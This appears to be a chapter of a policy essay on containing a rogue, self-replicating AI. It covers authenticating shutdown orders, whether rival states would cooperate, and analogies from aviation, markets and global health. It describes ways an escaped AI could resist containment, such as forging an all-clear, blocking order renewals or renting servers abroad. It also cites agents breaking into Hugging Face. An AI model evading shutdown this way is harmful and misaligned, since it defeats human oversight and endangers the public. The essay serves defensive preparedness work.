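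A carrier can also act on less proof if its action would do less damage. With the invented amounts used earlier, the Frankfurt carrier needed a 91% chance that the alarm was real to justify the financial risk of cutting off the whole hosting company, and two checks wouldn't establish that. But suppose that blocking only the infected servers for an hour would stop the harm equally well and cost the carrier €100,000 if the order were forged. The carrier would then need only about a 9% chance that the alarm was real, so one check would be enough. It could block the servers at once and use the hour to check further.

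### What the defenses cost in time

The times below are rough estimates, and they assume that everyone has prepared.

| Defense | Added delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a known number | 5 to 15 minutes, or until morning if nobody answers | The person who answers may know nothing about the order |
| Request portal | Minutes for registered users; hours or days for new ones | A forger may have a registered account |
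| Signed message | Seconds | Whoever steals the key can sign anything |
| Signers in several countries | 15 minutes to several hours | Too few of them may be reachable |
| Codes exchanged beforehand | A minute or two | Staff lose the codes, or someone copies them |
| Line that does not use the internet | Minutes | Few carriers have one |

Calling back is the simplest defense. It works against a cloned voice or a faked caller number because the engineer chooses which number to dial. CERT-AGID told Italian hotels to use the number on the court's official website. That is good advice for a hotel, but hackers have broken into police websites too, so a carrier should have the number on paper before the emergency. Someone also has to be there to answer at any hour. At the pace of Palisade's test, the number of AI copies would grow by about 20% during 15 minutes of checking, but would multiply by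 about 220 if the carrier had to wait from 2 a.m. until an office opened at nine.

Request portals make officials register before they can submit a request. Kodex, which about 60 companies were using by late 2024, also scores each official by past requests. Scoring works well for a detective who sends valid requests every week, but is much less suitable for containment, because a response team that has never asked anyone to disconnect a network would start with no record. Criminals also claim to sell Kodex accounts, and Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users in a year.

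Digital signatures are faster and harder to fake. The agency signs its order with a secret key, and the carrier's computer uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The order should also include the time and a serial number. Otherwise, a forger could copy a genuine order and resend it a month later.

Setting this up is the slow part because each carrier needs to know in advance whose public keys to trust. In 2021 Senator Ron Wyden and others proposed requiring US courts to digitally sign orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). The bill didn't become law, and it wouldn't have covered emergency requests, which never go before a court.

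Requiring several signatures protects against the theft of one key. Suppose five countries each hold a key and an order needs any three. If each signer has an 80% chance of responding within 15 minutes, there is about a 94% chance that at least three will respond in time, but only a 33% chance that all five will. If a forger has a 5% chance of stealing any given key, it has about a 0.1% chance of getting three. These figures assume that the keys are independent, so the countries shouldn't all store them on the same company's equipment.

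The DNS root key already has a safeguard of this kind. To use the key, ICANN needs at least three of seven trusted volunteers from different countries to attend a ceremony. They travel there in person, which works for an event planned months ahead but is too slow for an emergency. In February 2020, a broken safe lock delayed one ceremony by several days.

Codes exchanged beforehand can be checked without a computer. The engineer could ask the caller for the code on line 14 of a printed list, and both would then cross it out. Each carrier needs its own list, because one leaked copy of a shared list would let a forger give orders to every carrier. Delivering and replacing lists for all of the world's roughly 11,000 carriers would be a big job, so this method makes more sense for a few dozen of the largest.

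Codes are especially useful over satellite phones or radio, which might still work after a containment action has cut other connections, including many office phones. The caller still needs a code on a separate line because the line doesn't prove who is speaking. Network engineers' practice of vouching for one another has a similar limit, because it establishes that a colleague is trustworthy but not that he sent the message.

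### Hawaii had no all-clear ready

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state by phone and broadcast that a ballistic missile was on its way. The warning ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The employee who sent it had mistaken a drill for a real emergency.

By 8:10, the state's top military officer had contacted US Pacific Command to confirm there was no missile, according to the timeline in *Senate Hearing 115-879*. The agency posted a denial on Twitter at 8:20. Governor David Ige shared it four minutes later, and afterward admitted he hadn't known his Twitter password. The correction didn't go out over the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning and 35 minutes after the call to Pacific Command. The agency's checklist had no step for sending an all-clear.

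Authentication would not have caught this mistake. HI-EMA confirmed the same day that nobody had hacked its system (*Hawaii Emergency Management Agency statement on missile launch false alarm*, 2018). The alert came from the right agency through the right channel, and the phone carriers had no discretion to question it. A second person might have stopped it, since only the employee who sent the alert believed there was a missile. According to Fowlkes's *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018), Hawaii now requires two people to approve every alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay in correcting it.

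Pacific Command also found that its operations center couldn't receive text messages, so the center never got the false alert directly. The command later set up dedicated conference lines so that senior officers could reach the center even when many other people were calling.

A containment order needs an all-clear message written and tested in advance. The all-clear should go out over the same channel as the order, quote its serial number and carry the same number of signatures. If a tweet were accepted as an all-clear, the AI could post one itself. The signers also need a line that doesn't depend on their own networks, because the order might disconnect those networks and leave them unable to send a valid all-clear.

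Orders could also expire after two hours unless the signers renew them. This would limit the damage from a forged order even if nobody corrected it. But it would also give the AI a simple way to get its servers back, by keeping the signers from sending the renewal. Automatic expiry therefore seems reasonable for a precautionary block on a few addresses, but risky for a block on a network that responders know is full of copies of the AI.

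## Whether rival states would cooperate or suspect an attack

A valid signature can prove that a shutdown request came from Washington, but not that Washington is telling the truth. Suppose some of the AI's copies in the twenty-country case are running in a data center in Guizhou, a Chinese province with a large cloud industry, and the US government asks Beijing to disconnect the data center. Chinese officials might confirm within minutes who sent the request, but they would still have to decide whether the rogue AI was real or the United States had invented it to make them switch off their own computers. American officials would have the same problem if Beijing asked them to shut down a data center in Virginia.

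### Four groups of players and one rogue AI

Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues described, is one of the few public attempts to explore this problem. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, the participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

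The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their goals were unknown.

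The players wanted very different things depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They didn't think the United States could both confront China and cooperate with it, because it would be very hard to rush forces toward Taiwan while asking Beijing to collaborate closely.

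A wrong guess in the first week could therefore ruin the correct response a week later. Waiting for proof would also be difficult, and might be hardest when the evidence was weakest, since players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action.

They did find some steps that seemed right whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, including command and communications
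- isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

Isolating data centers would be the most useful of these steps for containment, because American companies could begin before anyone had established who was to blame. Protecting military communications could cause trouble abroad, because a country preparing for war would do the same, and Chinese intelligence might notice before any American diplomat called to explain. Players also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, which could look just as threatening. Their ideas for attacking the AI went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons, and Vermeer had warned that other nuclear powers could mistake a nuclear electromagnetic pulse for an attack on them.

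Every player had an American role, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether China would have helped. Nobody had to persuade China of anything, because the players learned from the script who was responsible. In a real emergency, Chinese officials would hear about the AI from the US government and might well ask how US officials knew.

All four groups thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis, and a way to tell whether an AI's attack was accidental or deliberate. One group added that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure way to talk.

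### How sure a government would need to be

The Chinese officials' choice resembles the Frankfurt carrier's. Let p be the probability they assign to the emergency being genuine. China gains B by cooperating if the emergency is genuine and loses L by cooperating if the request is a ruse. If refusing is worth zero, cooperating is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p is greater than L/(B + L).

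If L is three times B, p must exceed 75%. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two:

| L compared with B | How sure officials must be |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | Over 9% |
| Half | Over 33% |
| Equal | Over 50% |
| Three times | Over 75% |
| Ten times | Over 91% |

Governments have reason to set L high. A carrier that falls for a forged order might lose a lawsuit, while a country that disconnects its own data centers just before an attack could lose much more. Officials would not calculate p precisely, but the formula helps explain which requests a rival might accept.

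As with the Frankfurt carrier, a smaller request needs less proof. Blocking 300 named servers in Guizhou for two hours would do China little harm if the claim proved false. But it might contain less of the AI than disconnecting the whole data center, so asking for less helps only if L falls by more than B does.

B shrinks as the AI spreads, because disconnecting one data center achieves less once many others have copies. If B halves while L stays the same, the 75% threshold rises to 86%. Officials who wait an hour for better evidence may therefore need stronger evidence than they did at the start.

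### Evidence that a rival could check

A request for cooperation should, by itself, hardly change a rival state's estimate of the probability that the emergency is genuine, because a government planning a ruse would send the same request. Evidence is useful only if it is more likely to appear in a genuine emergency than in a ruse.

Suppose Chinese officials start out 20% sure that the emergency is real. The United States sends them a sample of the AI's files. The officials would expect a convincing sample in 90% of genuine emergencies and 30% of ruses, so they become 43% sure. The United States then disconnects one of its own large data centers. The officials would expect that in 80% of genuine emergencies but only 16% of ruses, so they become 79% sure, just above the 75% threshold. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

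The best evidence tends to be the kind that governments and companies least want to hand over.

| Evidence | Why it might persuade | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's files | Chinese engineers could run the AI on an isolated machine and watch what it does | A valuable American model, which China could keep |
| Records of its network traffic | Chinese companies could look for the same pattern | How US agencies monitor networks, perhaps including Chinese ones |
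| The United States disconnects its own infected machines first | A ruse would become expensive | Which American systems the AI has reached |
| Confirmation from a third country | A ruse would have to fool that country or involve it | That country's own infections |
| Copies that China finds by itself | China need not rely on American evidence | Nothing, unless China tells others |

The United States could partly avoid the problem for the files by sending a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, so that Chinese companies could search for exact copies without learning how the model works. But changing even one character in the file would produce a different hash, and a capable AI could make such a change every time it copied itself. A match would also show only that the file was there, and American spies could have planted it.

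Even solid proof that the AI existed wouldn't show whether its release was an accident. OpenAI didn't know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but a foreign government told the same thing after an attack on its own companies could easily have suspected a cover-up. OpenAI's technical report and the outside reviews would have made the story more believable, but they came weeks later.

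Confirmation from a third country may be the most practical of these options in the first few hours. If Singapore's response team had found the same AI on its own servers, it could tell its Chinese counterparts through APCERT, to which both belong, without revealing any American secrets. Beijing might still suspect that Singapore was repeating what Washington had told it, so the Singaporean team would need to send its own records.

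### Is a shared danger enough?

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that a rogue AI would threaten the Chinese government as much as the American one, and that both would therefore want to stop it. Chinese authorities helped against Conficker in 2009, and China's national emergency plan covers AI security incidents. The two governments also work together against drug trafficking, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) says their agencies jointly cracked several cases and caught dozens of suspects.

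China could also help without trusting the United States very much. It could search its own networks, remove any copies it found and say nothing. With this kind of parallel action, neither government would have to take orders from the other or admit that its systems were infected. But the United States wouldn't know which copies were gone, and might keep preparing for an attack from machines that China had already cleaned.

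The pessimistic view of cooperation starts from the rivalry over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed close to dominating the field. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks and could escalate to strikes on data centers. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought the leading AI powers were already in it.

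If governments think this way, both the country making an emergency request and the country receiving it have reason to be suspicious. China might distrust a request to switch off its own data centers, because a saboteur would want the same thing. An American official whose country's model had escaped might suspect that Chinese hackers had released it. Each side would also expect the other to call any sabotage an accident.

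*Superintelligence Strategy* argues from incentives and doesn't establish what either government has planned. It also gives loss of control as one reason for states to restrain each other's projects, which implies that governments would take a rogue AI seriously. But Chinese officials would already have reason to suspect a US request to shut down a data center. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so the request would come from the government that made the data center's chips hard to replace.

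Optimists mostly describe the benefit of helping if the request is honest (B), and pessimists the probability that it is honest (p), so both can be right. If the AI were knocking out power in Chinese cities, B could be ten times the loss from being deceived (L), and officials would have reason to help even if they thought there was only a one in ten chance that the Americans were being honest. Early on, with a few dozen copies and no visible damage in China, B would look small, and officials would need much more confidence in the Americans' honesty before helping. Cooperation would therefore become easier as containment became harder, which is the main reason to prepare the evidence and the contacts in advance.

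### The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to

The United States has now proposed the kind of back channel that RAND's players wanted. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

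President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began three days later. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but each government then published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed a new AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. It also listed, in a single sentence, a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents."

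The White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel," but called the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The Chinese text used "AI" throughout. The difference in terms may be harmless, but the two governments still have to agree on what counts as an incident.

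China's statement doesn't mention containment or specify what would trigger a warning, what it should contain, who would send or receive it, or how quickly the other side must answer. A government could use the channel to announce that an AI had escaped without asking for anything, and the other could reply politely and do nothing. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), called the statement "light on details."

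The hardest part to settle would probably be what should trigger a call. OpenAI's on-call staff didn't think the June 27 alert was serious enough to stop a test, so they would hardly have told the US government to warn Beijing. A low threshold would lead to many calls about laboratory mishaps that companies want to keep secret, while a high one might delay the first call until the AI had already crossed the border.

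It is also unclear whose AI the channel covers. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel would handle serious incidents involving each country's models. But the model that copied itself in Palisade's test was Chinese, and anyone can download it. If criminals in Brazil modified that model and lost control of it, officials in Beijing might not consider it theirs, and officials in Washington might assume Beijing already knew.

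In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two governments expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods might be as valuable as the channel, because engineers who had already compared methods could assess each other's evidence faster.

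He said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. On November 12, EconoTimes described the alert channel as also under development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but China's account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. Trump rejected global AI regulation that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He could still want the channel, since a warning line between two countries isn't global regulation. It remains unconfirmed whether anyone could use the channel by early December.

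### Hotlines that worked, and calls that went unanswered

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text rather than voice, which gave each side time to translate a message and think about the reply. They used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain what their warships in the Mediterranean were doing.

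In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this idea to cyberattacks. They arranged for their national response teams to exchange technical information, allowed their nuclear risk centers to carry messages about cyber incidents, and set up a secure phone line between senior officials. These arrangements were far more specific than the published AI plan because they gave engineers, duty officers and political leaders separate channels.

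A reliable communication link can't do much when one side believes the other is the attacker. In October 2016, the Obama administration used the risk-center link to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. The message arrived, but Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal.

The answer may also be wrong. On the night of February 7, 2018, American officers in Syria used a standing hotline to ask their Russian counterparts about a force attacking a post where US troops were stationed. The Russians said the force wasn't theirs. American aircraft then bombed it and killed an unknown number of Russian mercenaries. In the twenty-country case, an official in Beijing could say in good faith that there were no copies in Guizhou if the company running the data center there hadn't told her about them.

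A warning can also fail to reach the right people after a government receives it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw what looked like a missile rising from Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him his nuclear briefcase. The object was a rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. An AI warning would have to travel further, from a foreign ministry to a cloud company's night staff, within hours.

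China's record is less encouraging because the usual problem has been getting any answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior officials in Beijing. In February 2023, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. China refused the call and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for it.

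At the time, China had already suspended several kinds of military talks over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. The US and Chinese presidents agreed to restore high-level military communication only in November 2023. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), meetings between Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, had prepared the way. Chivvis (2026) discusses the Sullivan-Wang channel in the chapter "Moves in the Right Direction" of a Carnegie Endowment history. The channel helped because the two men met repeatedly, often for many hours, but it took months to produce results.

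Chinese officials may receive a call and still not answer it, either because they need permission from their leaders or because they are refusing it in protest. The two governments may also want different things from a hotline. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how China seemed to treat an earlier round of AI talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk. If China sees the new incident channel the same way, it might stop answering when relations worsen, and a rogue AI could itself make them worsen suddenly.

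In September the two countries' militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Unlike the AI channel, the memorandum could let American officers explain that they are protecting their own command systems from an AI and not preparing for war. It would be safest to call before starting, because an explanation given after Chinese intelligence has noticed the preparations will sound like an excuse.

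Kelly and colleagues argued that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline traditionally send each other test messages every hour. Regular tests of the AI channel would at least show whether anyone in Beijing answers at night. Whoever answers would also need some authority to act, or know whom to contact.

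## Emergency powers agreed in advance in aviation, markets and global health

In some other fields, people on duty already have the authority to act in an emergency, which whoever answers the US-China AI channel might lack. A single air traffic manager once cleared US airspace, and American stock exchanges can halt trading nationwide without seeking approval. By contrast, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a global emergency but can't make any government respond.

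Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, studied how earlier crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health led to international rules. They found that this process worked best where institutions, experts and monitoring already existed. They want tools such as shutdown protocols and circuit breakers to be ready before an AI crisis.

### Clearing the sky in two and a half hours

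On September 11, 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs nationwide after hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center. The verbal order came at 9:26 a.m. and the written one three minutes later, according to the aviation news service AIN (2007). At 9:42, the FAA's command center in Virginia learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, who was on his first day as the center's national operations manager, then ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport, according to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*.

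The commission counted about 4,500 aircraft. Later FAA figures reported by AIN range from 4,546 to 4,873, partly because officials counted different kinds of flights. All the aircraft landed without incident, and the airspace was clear shortly after 12:15 p.m.

Almost everything the order required was in place, although nobody had planned for this exact order. Controllers were already talking to the airliners by radio, and pilots must follow a controller's instructions unless an emergency on board prevents it. American and United had begun stopping their own takeoffs before the FAA acted. The United States and Canada had also grounded civil aviation for hours at a time in three Cold War exercises between 1960 and 1962, though with months of notice, even though the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, told Congress that this was the first time all civil aircraft in the country had been grounded.

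The order also depended on Canada. Airliners were still crossing the Atlantic, and those past the halfway point often lacked the fuel to turn back. The United States refused to let them in. Canada's transport minister, David Collenette, closed Canadian airspace to other traffic and accepted more than 200 of these flights, carrying over 30,000 people, although any of them might have carried hijackers. Controllers steered many away from the biggest cities. Gander, a town of about 10,000 in Newfoundland, took in 38 airliners and more than 6,500 people. Canada could have refused the flights under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, which lets any country close its airspace at once in an emergency as long as it treats foreign aircraft of all nationalities alike.

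Containment could push a threat across a border in the same way. If the United States cut off an AI's servers, the surviving copies might rent more machines in Canada, and American officials would again need a neighbor willing to accept some of the danger.

Airlines began flying again on September 13. Within two weeks, Congress approved $5 billion in compensation for them and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Sliney didn't have to settle who would pay before he gave the order, but the carrier in Frankfurt would have to consider that before it disconnected anyone.

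### Europe's ash cloud and the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments that each control part of a shared airspace can close it easily but struggle to agree on when to reopen it. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull spread ash across Europe. International guidance was to avoid ash altogether, because it can stop a jet engine, and nobody had set a safe concentration. One country after another closed its airspace from April 15. Airlines canceled about 100,000 flights over the following week, stranding millions of people.

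Transport ministers met by video on April 19 and agreed to divide airspace into zones by ash concentration. The next day Britain's regulator allowed flights through air with up to two milligrams of ash per cubic meter, a limit it had worked out with engine makers. The old rule had been simple and measurable but far too sensitive, and replacing it took five days, with enormous losses in the meantime.

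In May the European Commission and Eurocontrol, the organization that coordinates Europe's air traffic, set up a crisis cell to bring governments, airlines, airports and controllers together quickly. The cell gathers information and proposes a common response, but each country decides whether to close its own airspace. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines canceled about 900 of some 90,000 flights over three days. The cell and the new ash limits probably helped, but so did the weather and the coarser ash, which fell out of the air sooner.

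The EU's Cyber Blueprint provides something similar to this for a network emergency. A crisis cell can at least keep officials from working with different information, which would help a lot in the twenty-country case.

No such cell coordinated the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia, and the two accidents killed 346 people. China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the plane by 6 p.m. on March 11. European regulators and many others followed on March 12. That evening the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. Canada acted on March 13, and the FAA did so a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

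Regulators usually defer to the country that certified an aircraft, because its engineers know the design best. With the Boeing 737 MAX, that country was the United States, which was among the last to ground the plane. The same could happen if an American company's model escaped, since the US government might be slow to accept that the model was the cause. Other countries could block the model on their own networks without waiting. Grounding a MAX in Shanghai removed the danger from that plane, but blocking the model in China would not stop copies on American servers from spreading elsewhere.

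Countries lifted the ban just as unevenly. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and the EU did so in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Some networks blocked in a containment action might likewise stay blocked in one country for years after another country had reconnected them.

### Trading halts that nobody has to approve

The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% on October 19, 1987. The following year, US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which are rules set in advance for halting trading nationwide (Connault, *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*).

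The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the current system works. Every morning, a shared data system calculates the index levels that would mark falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. It receives a new index value every second during the trading day. If the index falls 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, and the exchange that lists each share orders a 15-minute halt in trading it. The same happens at 13%, although neither halt can begin after 3:25 p.m. or occur twice in a day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day.

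The system halted trading four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. Each halt came at the 7% level.

- March 9: 9:34:13 a.m.
- March 12: 9:35:44 a.m.
- March 16: 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the market opened
- March 18: 12:56:17 p.m.

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading in each halt, and all the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of its end. The working group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. The group's members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own system. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, including 12% down on March 16. These falls don't necessarily show that the halts failed, because a halt is meant to give people time to think, and the lower prices may have been right.

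The weak point was the Chicago exchange group CME, where investors trade contracts on the future value of the S&P 500, because it didn't receive the automatic alerts directly. Its staff waited for the New York Stock Exchange to announce each halt on a conference call, then stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. A minute is still very fast for containment, and it was possible because the exchanges and regulators were already on the call each time before the index's fall reached 7%. National response teams could also start a call when they first suspect that an AI is spreading, instead of waiting until they are sure.

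The data systems run tests four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing for a 2019 test of a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the next morning. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts.

A threshold can also go out of date. Under the original rules, trading stopped when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points, and by October 27, 1997, the first trigger of 350 points was a fall of only about 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour that afternoon. When it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which triggered the next halt and closed the market early. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds.

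That second plunge fits a common worry about circuit breakers, the magnet effect. Someone who expects trading to stop after a 7% fall may rush to sell at 6%, helping to cause the halt. China ran into this problem in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a full closure at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it hit both again and closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the system that night. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

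In the United States, however, the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts and that selling pressure eased afterward. The WFE has an interest in this result, and three of the halts came so early in the day that traders had little time to rush to sell beforehand. Still, the contrast with China suggests that a magnet effect depends a lot on where the thresholds are set.

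A public threshold for cutting networks could cause a rush to move data before the threshold is reached. If customers knew that a cloud region would go offline at 1,000 infected machines, many would start moving their data at 800. Their transfers would fill the connections responders needed and might carry infected files elsewhere.

### Dollars on standby

Central banks have a cross-border arrangement, the swap line, that needs much less automation. Many foreign banks borrow and lend in US dollars, which their own central banks can't create. Under a swap line, the US Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and they later reverse the trade at the same exchange rate, with interest. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its commercial banks and takes the loss if one of them fails to repay.

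The Federal Reserve opened temporary dollar swap lines with other central banks in December 2007. In 2013 it made permanent its lines with the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. The lines have no numerical trigger, and a central bank asks for dollars when its banks are short of them.

On Sunday, March 15, 2020, the six central banks jointly made the dollars cheaper and offered them for longer periods. Banks were borrowing heavily within the week, and the Fed opened temporary lines to nine more countries. Outstanding borrowing reached about $450 billion by late May, and the dollar shortage eased, though the Fed was also buying bonds on a huge scale.

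The central banks could move this fast because lawyers had settled the contracts years earlier and the same staff dealt with each other regularly. Both sides also gained, since the borrowers got dollars and the Fed avoided a panic abroad that would have reached American markets. But the permanent lines connect close allies, and China has none with the Fed, so the arrangement is little evidence of whether rivals could build one.

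### An alarm that nobody has to obey

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, are the closest thing to a worldwide emergency law. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to report it to WHO if it could be an international emergency. WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response. He normally consults a committee of experts first, but he makes the final decision.

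The duty to report is legally binding, but the regulations define the measures that WHO recommends after a declaration as non-binding advice. Governments wrote them this way because they wanted to keep control of their own borders, hospitals and quarantine laws. WHO cannot punish a country that ignores its advice. A country may also go further than WHO recommends. If its measures seriously disrupt travel or trade, it must give WHO its scientific reasons, but WHO can only ask it to reconsider.

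WHO has sometimes declared emergencies late. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, after more than 900 people had died in West Africa. WHO officials had worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

With COVID-19, the delay was shorter but the disease spread faster. WHO's committee was split when it met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and the Director-General declared an emergency on January 30. Confirmed cases rose that week from 581 to 7,818, about 13-fold, partly because testing increased. An AI doubling every 54 minutes would grow that much in less than three and a half hours. Many governments did little through February even after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

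WHO was much quicker in 2026. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, on May 15, according to WHO Africa. The Director-General declared an emergency early on May 17. He said in a briefing that it was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the committee (WHO (2026)). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. WHO issued formal recommendations on May 22 in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

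By the time of the declaration, the Democratic Republic of the Congo already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths (WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). The virus had been circulating before anyone detected it. By November 17 the country had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, and insecurity was the greatest obstacle to expanding the response (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). There was no approved vaccine. A decision in two days could not make up for late detection and a lack of tools, and an AI playbook could fail for the same reasons.

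Governments also ignored the WHO advice that mattered most to the affected countries. WHO had told every country outside the outbreak to keep its borders open and not to restrict travel or trade, because closures push people toward unmonitored crossings and slow aid. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the United States and Canada suspended visas for residents of three African countries, and that Rwanda barred foreigners who had recently been in Congo. The Director-General asked them to reconsider, warning that such measures could discourage countries from reporting cases. According to Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), the US government urged European countries in June to restrict travel too, and the European Commission replied that there was no evidence for doing so.

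Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency," and WHO decided the Ebola outbreak did not qualify as one. The South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, notes that the amendments give WHO no new powers. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* also states that the Director-General's recommendations remain non-binding.

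The United States rejected the amendments in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a joint statement by the health secretary and the secretary of state. Italy and Israel also rejected them. Such amendments apply to every member country that doesn't reject them by a deadline. This rule would be useful in an agreement on containment because the agreement wouldn't have to wait for each country to ratify it, as the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention does. But some countries, including Germany, still need to pass their own law after the deadline.

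Helen Clark, who co-chairs the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, thinks emergency declarations inherently come too late. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring a Health Emergency is a ‘Signal of Failure, Not a Starting Point’*, reported her view that preventable emergencies happen when officials neglect local health care and miss early signals. WHO declared an emergency over mpox in 2022 and again in 2024, after the virus had circulated for more than 50 years. For AI, her argument would support spending on monitoring and on security at laboratories and cloud companies, where staff can still stop an escape without outside help.

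### Which of this could work on the internet?

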